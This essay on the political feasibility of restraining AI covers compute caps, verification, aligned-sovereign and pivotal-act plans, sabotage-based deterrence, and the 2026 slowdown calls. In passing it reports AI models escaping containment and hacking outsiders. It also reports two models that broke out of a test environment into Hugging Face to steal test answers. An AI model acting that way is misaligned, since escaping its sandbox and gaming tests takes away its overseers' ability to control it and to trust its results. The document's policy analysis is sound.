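The main reply is that political will may grow in the meantime. Carlsmith expects it could change dramatically as AI transforms daily life and evidence of danger builds up, and notes that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the American government "wakes up" to the danger and a treaty with China suddenly becomes a mainstream option. Warning signs have already appeared: the Center for American Progress cites recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked outsiders, and argues that the two governments should use their talks to gain time.

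Alarm doesn't always lead to treaties. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger finds it far from obvious that governments became more open to arms control because of Cold War false alarms, in which technical faults made officials fear an imminent nuclear attack. A change of leadership or social unrest can also make an agreement between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book of that name.

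A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the timing:

chance of a working limit = chance that governments agree × chance that they can still enforce it

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of agreement rises from 5 percent now to 20 percent in 2030, while the chance that governments could enforce a limit falls from 80 to 30 percent. The overall chance of an enforceable agreement rises from 4 to 6 percent, so waiting has helped. If the chance of enforcement falls to 10 percent instead, the overall chance halves to 2 percent. The chances of agreement and enforcement may also be linked, because the most frightening warning could come from a model already too widely copied to control.

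Governments can slow the technical decline without agreeing to a limit. Barnett recommends that they track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip-making in a few countries and fund research on monitoring. These steps don't commit anyone to a pause, so they need much less political will. They would be worth taking even for a government that thought a treaty unlikely, provided the downsides were small.

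### Pacts that need little trust

Some proposals would require much less of rivals than a compute cap, and the two sides wouldn't need the same motives to agree. Maurer shows that President Nixon's negotiators pursued several aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But mismatched aims can ruin a meeting. At the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls on chips lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie opposes trading chips for safety promises. Such a trade would also give China the chips at once, in return for conduct that the American government could not yet check.

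Another Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary, published in July, notes that China has an extensive system for registering and testing models, and argues that both countries would gain from sharing what they learn about tests and safeguards. Each government would regulate its own companies, so neither would have to admit inspectors or trust the other's promises. This could reduce accidents, but it would not stop either country from racing.

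Daley's proposal lies between shared research and a cap. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records, but could still train whatever it liked. Each would get some warning of a rival's sudden advance without giving up any capability. This would also give both governments practice at counting chips, which a later cap would require. The proposal appeals most to countries that expect to stay roughly level. A country that expected its small lead to become permanent would lose by giving its rival notice.

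Goldstein and Salib would remove the race by having both countries back the same AI laboratory. They stress how bad it would be to come second, which gives either government a reason to consider sharing. But whichever country had the better methods would have to hand them over at the start, so this plan needs far more trust than the others.

The arrangement that requires the least trust involves no agreement. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries might restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Carlsmith considers this dangerously unstable, since it fails as soon as one side learns to protect its data centres, but sees some value in combining it with a treaty. Each country could build its approved data centres where the other could destroy them, so that neither would gain much by expelling the inspectors.

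## Would an aligned sovereign AI avoid the need for political agreement?

When rival states try to limit AI, at least one government has to trust, inspect or threaten another. If one developer could build an aligned sovereign, a very capable AI with the right goals and a broad mandate, nobody would have to sign a treaty. But the developer would still depend on other people at almost every stage, and some of them could stop the plan by force.

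### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a sovereign from an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue very long-range aims.

Genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes from a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. A genie that obeyed an order to stop every other AI project would have to act all over the world, largely on its own judgement. Genies are also not obviously safer than sovereigns, because much depends on who gives the orders.

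*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the goal of doing what humanity would want on reflection with a simple example. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. The AI would similarly look past people's stated requests and act where their considered wishes agree.

This goal has a political purpose as well as a moral one. Yudkowsky wanted to give the programmers no more say than anyone else, and to give nobody a reason to fight over the AI's starting rules. In one thought experiment, terrorists build the AI. An outsider would want the terrorists to distrust their own convictions and include everyone's considered wishes, and the terrorists would want the same from a programmer they despised.

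A related idea, the "pivotal act", requires less of the AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website about alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Using a limited AI to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence would count, but curing cancer would not. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argued that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, because any AI able to stop every other project is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

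MIRI once expected to build a world-changing AI itself. It later planned around a smaller system that would carry out one pivotal act, and its researchers have since drafted a treaty.

### Why it might need less politics

A developer that could build an aligned sovereign in secret would not need consent from the veto players who could block a US-China compute cap. Supporters of the unilateral route mostly accept that it is unlikely to work, but they think governments are even less likely to act in time.

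A commenter on a 2022 post about pivotal acts argued that the less technical ability people have, the more political ability they need, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both.

A country that simply imposed limits on its rivals could also keep its methods secret, avoiding the obstacle that Carlsmith sees in cooperative schemes.

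### Lead, secrecy and consent

The developer first needs enough of a lead to get the AI's goals right before anyone else builds something dangerous. Carlsmith calls spending this time on safety "burning a lead", and notes that it can last only as long as the lead does. Finke estimates that the American lead over China is only about seven months. A single company's lead is probably shorter, because it also has American competitors. If alignment takes two years, neither lead is long enough.

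Secrecy would help, but it is hard to keep. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and employees change jobs. Even the Manhattan Project, with an army guarding it, failed to keep Soviet spies out. Cloud companies could also cut off a developer that rents its chips.

The host government therefore has to approve the project, or at least leave it alone. Persuading one government is much easier than persuading several, which is the strongest argument for the unilateral route. But the government would be approving a system that acts without asking its permission. A president who wanted to win the AI race would presumably prefer a genie that took presidential orders. The developer would have to explain why the most powerful system in the world should follow humanity's considered wishes instead, and the president could take over the project.

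### What the intention does to everyone else

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues that a plan to shut down other AI projects by force does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees cooperate badly with outsiders and, as the team grows, start to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Other laboratories hear about the plan from former staff, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder.

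Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves. A developer is likely to reach other surprising capabilities before the most advanced AI. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation.

Several readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts understood this option but were much more pessimistic about it. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. If the UN doesn't care about the danger, telling a worried lab that the job belongs to the UN achieves nothing.

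In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that several states and companies could make the change together, each building a part. Critch's example was a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky thought the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused.

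Yudkowsky is right that any system able to stop dangerous AI everywhere would involve coercion, whoever built it. But Critch's point about the years before such a system exists still holds. If states build it gradually and openly, others have time to object and bargain, whereas a laboratory with a secret plan gives them a reason to panic.

### Would rivals let the project finish?

Foreign governments have stronger ways to respond than competing laboratories do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, either by covert cyberattack or by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first for fear of retaliation. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would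 provoke the sabotage it needs to avoid.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary of the paper, explains why rivals would object to the project whether or not it succeeded. A builder that keeps control of the superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security, while a loss of control can undermine everyone's. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it.

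An aligned sovereign is meant to be a third possibility, in which the builder deliberately gives up control to a system that serves everyone. This removes the motive for sabotage only if rivals believe it. Suppose a rival government values extinction at 0, a world run by the builder at 0.2 and a world run by a fair sovereign at 0.7. Let f be the chance that the AI escapes its intended goals and kills everyone, and b the rival's confidence that those goals really are fair. To the rival, letting the project finish is worth:

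(1 − f) × [b × 0.7 + (1 − b) × 0.2]

If sabotage is worth 0.3, because it gains time but risks war, and f is 50 percent, the rival will hold back only if b is above 80 percent. If f is 60 percent, letting the project finish is worth at most 0.28, so the rival will attack even if it fully trusts the builder's intentions. (All these numbers are invented.)

To convince a rival that the AI would serve all humanity, the builder would probably have to let the rival's experts examine the AI and its training. That would expose the project to copying or attack, much as treaty inspections do. The examination might still not settle the question, because even developers can interpret only parts of a trained model. Verifying the promise would therefore be at least as demanding as verifying a compute cap.

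Critics doubt that this kind of deterrence would hold. As Carlsmith objects, countries may learn to protect their projects. A country also has to know when to strike a rival's project. Better algorithms are much harder to observe than new data centres, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable.

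If the critics are right, a unilateral project has a better chance of finishing. But a government that is no longer confident it can sabotage the project later may attack sooner, or with more force. The weakness of deterrence therefore only modestly strengthens the case for an aligned sovereign.

### Acceptance after the fact

If the developer succeeds anyway, a superintelligent sovereign might be able to stay in power whether or not people accept it. Yudkowsky's design is supposed to prevent this. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the arrangement, the system would shut down or replace itself with something they did want.

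However, extrapolated wishes are those people would have after learning and thinking more, so protests by actual people would not necessarily count as a refusal. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, just as America in 2000 would have shocked Americans in 1800. The public would then have great difficulty telling success from failure, because in both cases they might see something appalling and be told that their wiser selves approve.

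One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the design would need one. Politically, this would replace ratification by many governments with the consent of one person the programmers chose.

Carlsmith worries that efforts to restrain AI in general could concentrate power, and that worry applies here too. Within a country, a regulator can be separate from the companies it regulates. America's aviation authority certifies planes but doesn't build them. There is no neutral third party between countries, so the power to forbid AI development tends to end up with whoever controls the strongest AI. The risk is greatest if all development moves into a single project, or if one state enforces the rules through overwhelming military superiority.

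Fear of this outcome makes the strategy less feasible even before the AI exists. Legislators, generals, companies and foreign governments have good reason to resist while they still can if they expect to lose their influence permanently.

Ordinary AI development could also concentrate power in a company or a government, so stopping a sovereign would not remove the danger. Carlsmith suggests that institutions set up to restrain AI could divide oversight among several bodies, publish what they do and have their powers expire after a fixed time. These safeguards suit a regulator better than a sovereign, because an AI that must obey several bodies and can lose its mandate on a fixed date no longer has the freedom of action that was supposed to make politics unnecessary.

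The unilateral route therefore replaces broad agreement beforehand with a technical success that nobody can yet guarantee, and people would still have to accept the result afterward. The earlier formula for a proposal's value shows how much depends on the technical part. Suppose lasting success has a value of 100. If a treaty that collapses has a value of -20, adopting it is worthwhile when its chance of lasting is above about 17 percent. If a failed sovereign has a value of -100, because it causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, building one is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50 percent.

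A supporter can answer that someone else will soon build a misaligned superintelligence anyway, so failure would make things only slightly worse. If that is true, even a small chance of success could justify the attempt. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is without the project, and a developer who overestimated that risk could convince itself that a reckless attempt was justified.

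### One company, one state or many

The political demands also depend on who builds the sovereign.

| Builder | Support needed beforehand | Who could stop it | Who would have to accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Staff, investors, chip suppliers and a tolerant government | The host government, competitors or foreign states | Almost everyone else, including the host government |
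| One state | Political leaders, the armed forces and probably the legislature | Rival states, by sabotage or war | Rival states and the state's own public |
| An international project | All the leading AI powers | Any major member that withdraws | States outside the project and the members' own publics |

A company needs the least agreement at the start, but it has the least protection and the weakest claim to act for humanity. It might also reach a similar position gradually. *Superintelligence 15* observes that AIs that need human approval may be too slow to compete with more autonomous ones, so customers might grant wider and wider mandates without any single dramatic decision. That route avoids a confrontation, but nobody would have chosen the resulting system's goals on behalf of everyone, so there would be little reason to expect it to be an aligned sovereign.

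A state can pass laws, pay for the project and defend its data centres, but it also alarms its rivals much more. Carlsmith describes a milder version from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. This would spread power among more governments than a national project would. But China would still face a rival coalition's terms, and Carlsmith warns that heavier pressure raises the risk of war between great powers.

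An international project would give its members the least reason to sabotage it and would have the best claim to legitimacy, but it would require the treaty that the sovereign AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The leading country would have to share its methods, which Carlsmith expects its security officials to find very hard to accept. The members would also have to agree on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky's proposal could help, since they would not need to settle in advance what humanity wants. But each government would have to accept that the AI might overrule it in the name of its own citizens' considered wishes, a far larger concession than admitting inspectors to a data centre.

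## How quickly can a proposal move from unthinkable to possible?

A compute cap and a jointly built aligned sovereign both need officials to accept something most of them reject today. But officials and company leaders sometimes change their minds within months, so an estimate of feasibility can go out of date quickly. Political scientists have several theories of how such shifts in opinion happen, and the calls for an AI slowdown in 2026 are a good case for testing them.

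### The Overton window

"Overton window" is the popular term for the range of policies that a politician can safely support. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argued in the 1990s that politicians mostly follow this range and rarely set it. A think tank would therefore achieve more by changing what the public finds acceptable than by lobbying individual legislators.

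The Overton window is a useful reminder that public opinion is a soft constraint, but it isn't much of a theory. It doesn't specify who has to find a policy acceptable, and American voters, American senators and the Chinese leadership could have quite different windows. No one has an agreed way to measure the window's edges, so people tend to decide that a policy was inside it only after the policy has passed. The concept also puts all policies on a single line, whereas a voter might accept a total ban on superintelligence and still object to foreign inspectors. Nor does it explain what moves the window or how fast.

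### Theories of sudden change

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon did 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government to find out why some issues suddenly get attention. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. Elections, new appointments and shifts in the national mood change what leaders are willing to do.

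A "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a finished proposal and a receptive leadership coincide. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or people feel they have dealt with the problem. There is rarely time to draft a treaty while the window is open, which is probably the best argument for MIRI's decision to write one before any government wants it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that governments can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small groups of officials, companies and experts. Members of each group share a favourable view of their issue, so policy barely changes for years. Opponents can weaken a group's control by spreading a more negative view of the issue and taking the dispute somewhere new, such as the courts or another committee. Each success attracts more critics, and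 policy changes in a burst.

American nuclear power is one of their main cases. For decades, a congressional committee that favored the industry oversaw it, until critics took their complaints to licensing hearings, courts and state governments. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. The most famous accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, after much of this change, so it can't have started the decline. AI policy might also change before a disaster.

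The economist Timur Kuran studied why revolutions surprise almost everyone. *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (Kuran, 1989) appeared a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. Kuran argues that people who want change often hide that wish while speaking out is risky, and that each person has a threshold, the share of others who must speak out before that person will.

Imagine ten senior people at AI companies who all privately want a slowdown (the numbers follow an example of Kuran's). One will call for it publicly whatever the others do. The other nine will join once 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent of the group have spoken. At first only one person, or 10 percent of the group, speaks out, and nobody follows. Now suppose an accident lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10 percent. The second person speaks, which brings in the third, and so on until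 nine of the ten have spoken. Private opinion has hardly changed, but an observer counting public statements would have seen support jump from 10 to 90 percent.

A strategist who accepts Kingdon's theory should track elections and appointments, and keep proposals ready. One who accepts Baumgartner and Jones's should look for new places to take the dispute. If Kuran is right, anonymous surveys are the best early sign of change, though even they won't reveal when people will start to speak up.

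### The slowdown calls of 2026

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Quartz reported that Anthropic wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, and that it would not pause alone. The company had already retreated from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

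In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. At the end of the month AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause.

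Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was starting to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like the ones in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
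2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the essay. The leaders of the other three top American AI companies agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

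These executives supported something much milder than a global pause. Both Amodei and Altman stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who doesn't want a pause has less reason to examine whether one could happen.

### Resistance in Washington and Beijing

President Trump responded on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering" the same day.

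Amodei wanted China to accept limits on the pace of AI while the United States kept restricting China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese commentators objected to this. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, describes the proposal as an attempt to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. It adds that Anthropic was planning an enormous share sale and had signed contracts for huge amounts of computing power. A party newspaper has its own reasons to argue this, but some Americans were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but asked why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

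Other governments were more receptive. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that during the UN General Assembly's opening week, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so the declaration made a global limit only slightly more likely.

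### The summit, the accord and the missing dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and the White House published the results late on 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they didn't agree to any limits. The dialogue's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

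On 29 September, 15 days after dismissing the need for guardrails, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Meta's inclusion suggests that a company can accept auditors and still oppose a coordinated slowdown, so accepting them is weak evidence of support for a slowdown.

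Both governments had promised to hold the next session of their dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they did. The talks were still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the visit would advance the dialogue. Published accounts list AI among the topics the leaders discussed but mention no separate session. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account mentions no specific safety mechanism.

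The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new statement. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has to stop building anything to keep that promise, and nobody has explained how each could check that the other is keeping it. In the same week, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

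### Talk, commitments and conduct

Anthropic has changed its behavior more visibly than the others. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

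These are small steps by Amodei's own standard. The September essay suggested that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about 12 percent of one year. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training run would have slipped anyway. Still, a delay costs a company more than an essay does, and other companies can copy it. (Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the news, so investors may punish caution less than executives fear, although a single day's price is weak evidence.)

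| | Talk | Commitments | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants slower progress, opposes a pause | Outside evaluators, a 14-day wait before new models help build the next | Evaluators at work, one training run delayed |
| OpenAI | Supports pacing | Outside evaluators | Agreements with evaluators, share sale postponed |
| American government | Trump opposes global rules | Voluntary accord with companies, dialogue and incident channel with China | Tighter chip controls, no limit on AI |
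| Chinese government | First criticised the slowdown calls, later urged coordination on safety | Dialogue and incident channel | No known slowdown |

Most of the change is in the first two columns. Talk changed within days and commitments within weeks, but the only reported slowdown in training amounts to weeks at one company. Strategists who update on speeches alone will overestimate how much has changed, but if they wait for a treaty they will miss early signs such as evaluators with desks inside the companies.

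### How well do the theories fit?

Kingdon's theory fits the autumn of 2026 fairly well. The Hugging Face attack made the problem vivid, and Amodei had a plan ready, but willing leadership was missing because Trump wanted to win the AI race. The result was a voluntary accord, which was about the most an unwilling president would accept. Republican losses in the November midterms may make the new Congress more receptive, and Amodei's second essay, which outlines a law, appeared just in time for it.

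Kingdon's theory could explain almost any result. If Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027, one could say the policy window was open, and if it doesn't, that the politics weren't ready. To test the theory, someone would have to specify in advance how to tell whether political leaders are receptive.

Baumgartner and Jones measure bursts mainly by government action, such as laws and spending. By that standard, attention had surged by December 2026 but no burst had happened. However, they find that a surge can leave behind new institutions that keep working after the public loses interest. Auditors, embedded evaluators and the incident channel could last in this way, and evaluators in particular would make a later limit easier to check.

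The executives came to agree so quickly that it looks like one of Kuran's cascades. The July statement also fits his theory, since signing is much less risky for an employee when a thousand others sign on the same day. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe claimed in 2023, without giving figures, that many leaders of AI companies would say in private, but not in public, that development ought to stop.

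Amodei gives a different explanation in the September essay, saying that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. By this account, Amodei came to a new opinion rather than revealing a hidden one. Both explanations could be partly true. In June, Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that milder policies had once felt like the only ones possible. If many people asked only for milder policies because they thought stronger ones were infeasible, their silence about the stronger ones helped make them infeasible.

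The difference matters for forecasting because hidden opinions can surface all at once after a small push, while opinions that depend on evidence should keep moving as evidence arrives, and could move back if a few quiet years follow. Kuran's theory also works less well for governments. An American president can ask for a treaty without waiting for others to speak, and Trump has given no sign that he privately wants one.

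### Why popular support is not enough

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI is developing too fast. Politicians can ignore this majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. Suppose, for illustration, that 64 percent of voters want slower AI and 20 percent want faster AI. If 3 percent of the first group would change their vote over it, a politician who supports a slowdown gains 1.9 percent of the electorate. If 12 percent of the second group would change theirs, perhaps because their jobs or savings depend on AI, the politician loses 2.4 percent and ends up with fewer votes, even though more than three times as many people want slower AI as want faster AI.

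American gun policy is the standard example of a popular proposal failing to become law. Around 2013, about 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. It failed partly because gun owners who opposed it were much more likely than its supporters to choose candidates based on the issue.

The poll question also doesn't show what respondents want to happen. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a global pause, a law on chatbots for children, or only a few years of less change at work.

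The share of voters who care can rise quickly, though, especially after an accident or a wave of job losses. A large but indifferent majority does little in an ordinary year, but it is still worth having because politicians who act in a crisis will then have most people on their side. Campaigners who can't raise the 64 percent much further might do better to make some of those people care more.

### Should campaigners ask for what they think is needed?

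Leahy and Gabe argue that too many people in AI safety privately believe only a global pause would be enough, but ask for milder laws that have a better chance of passing. They call this lying, and also bad strategy. To people who feel trapped by the Overton window, they reply, "YOU ARE the Overton window." Each person who keeps quiet makes a pause look like a fringe view, and officials then tell the people who do speak up that most experts disagree with them.

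Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that officials take the danger more seriously when people state it plainly. He thinks an apologetic tone or a retreat to smaller risks suggests that the real worry is not respectable. His evidence is mostly personal experience, and officials who agree to meet MIRI are probably more open to its message than most.

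One reader of Leahy and Gabe's essay objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another wondered whether many of the people who stayed silent disagreed with a halt, in which case pressuring them to speak up would amount to calling their disagreement cowardice. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that few social movements would have succeeded if they had refused to compromise.

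Calling for a pause could also backfire more directly. Opponents can present every modest rule as the first step towards a shutdown. Officials have limited time, and may not invite back somebody whose request they consider absurd. Company engineers, whose help any monitoring system would need, may see the campaigners as enemies. If one party adopts the cause, the other may reject it automatically, and the US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds vote. A demand that governments cannot meet quickly may make its supporters look foolish if a few years pass without a catastrophe.

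### Experiments on radical flanks

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Whether it helps or harms the moderates is partly an empirical question. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

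In these experiments, radical tactics by the second group increased support for the moderate group, which looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. This is a problem for people who hope that calling for a global pause will make compute caps seem moderate, because most pause campaigners make their radical demand by ordinary means, such as petitions, books and meetings with legislators.

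Campaigners who use more disruptive tactics risk losing support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found across six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movement carrying them out, because people identified less with the protesters. A radical group may therefore help its moderate allies while making itself less popular, which would be worthwhile only for people who want what the moderates are asking for.

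Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that week could have contributed.

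*Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (Cialdini et al., 1975) tested extreme requests more directly. When students were asked only to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, about 17 percent agreed. Among students who had first refused to counsel young offenders every week for two years, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip. But in a second experiment, when a different person made the smaller request after the larger one was refused, only about 10 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent of those who heard only the smaller request. The researchers concluded that people were returning a concession, which works only if the same person makes both requests.

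If this carries over to politics, a group that demands a pause and then settles for a reporting law may gain from having asked for more, but a separate group that wanted the reporting law all along gains nothing. It may not carry over, because the groups studied were small, the favour was trivial, and a senator with lobbyists on both sides is in a very different position from a student stopped on campus. None of these studies measured whether a legislature passed anything.

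### Step or substitute?

The events of 2026 don't settle the argument, because many things changed at once. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement in September, and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on it in November. Amodei had already suggested such a limit before Aguirre's statement, so this sequence isn't clear evidence that a radical demand made a milder one respectable. The reaction to Amodei's proposal is evidence against the idea that a mild request avoids a backlash. He asked only for slower progress and rejected a pause, yet Trump promised that the proposal "won't stop our progress", and David Sacks, a former White House official, called it regulatory capture.

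The best approach probably depends on who is speaking. A group that meets officials every week has more to lose from an unwelcome demand than a group officials have never invited. Many groups can also do both, by saying openly that they want a pause and supporting milder laws in the meantime. This fails only if the milder law makes the stronger one less likely. Leahy and Gabe feared that companies' voluntary safety policies would have that effect. The White House accord could make a later cap either more or less likely. Its auditors could develop the skills and records that a cap would need. But Kingdon found that policy windows close when people feel they have dealt with a problem, and a president who has signed an accord can tell voters that it has dealt with this one.

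## Which reasoning errors distort these judgements?

Arguments about whether governments could adopt a global pause or a compute cap often contain the same errors. Some errors make a radical proposal look less feasible than it is, others make it look more feasible, and a few can do either. Researchers have tested several of them, but mostly on subjects such as guns and climate change, so their size in AI politics is uncertain.

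### Treating refusal as permanent

A common pessimistic error is to conclude that nobody can do something from the claim that nobody will. One opponent of an AI pause wrote that no politician would "stand in front of that freight train", which makes a prediction about what politicians want sound like a claim that a pause is physically impossible. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls that in about 2023 AI safety experts in Berkeley called technical progress unstoppable. In 2026 the White House used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Cutting off a finished model is a far smaller step than a global pause, but it shows that a government can overrule a leading AI company when it wants to.

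A strategist can catch this error by asking whether the obstacle would disappear if the people refusing changed their minds tomorrow. If it would, the obstacle is unwillingness, and the strategist should estimate how likely they are to change their minds.

Judgements of political feasibility go wrong if they treat today's opinion as fixed. People also tend to have an outdated view of what the public thinks now. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, cite research in which perceptions of public opinion lagged some decades behind actual opinion, especially where opinion had changed and the law had not.

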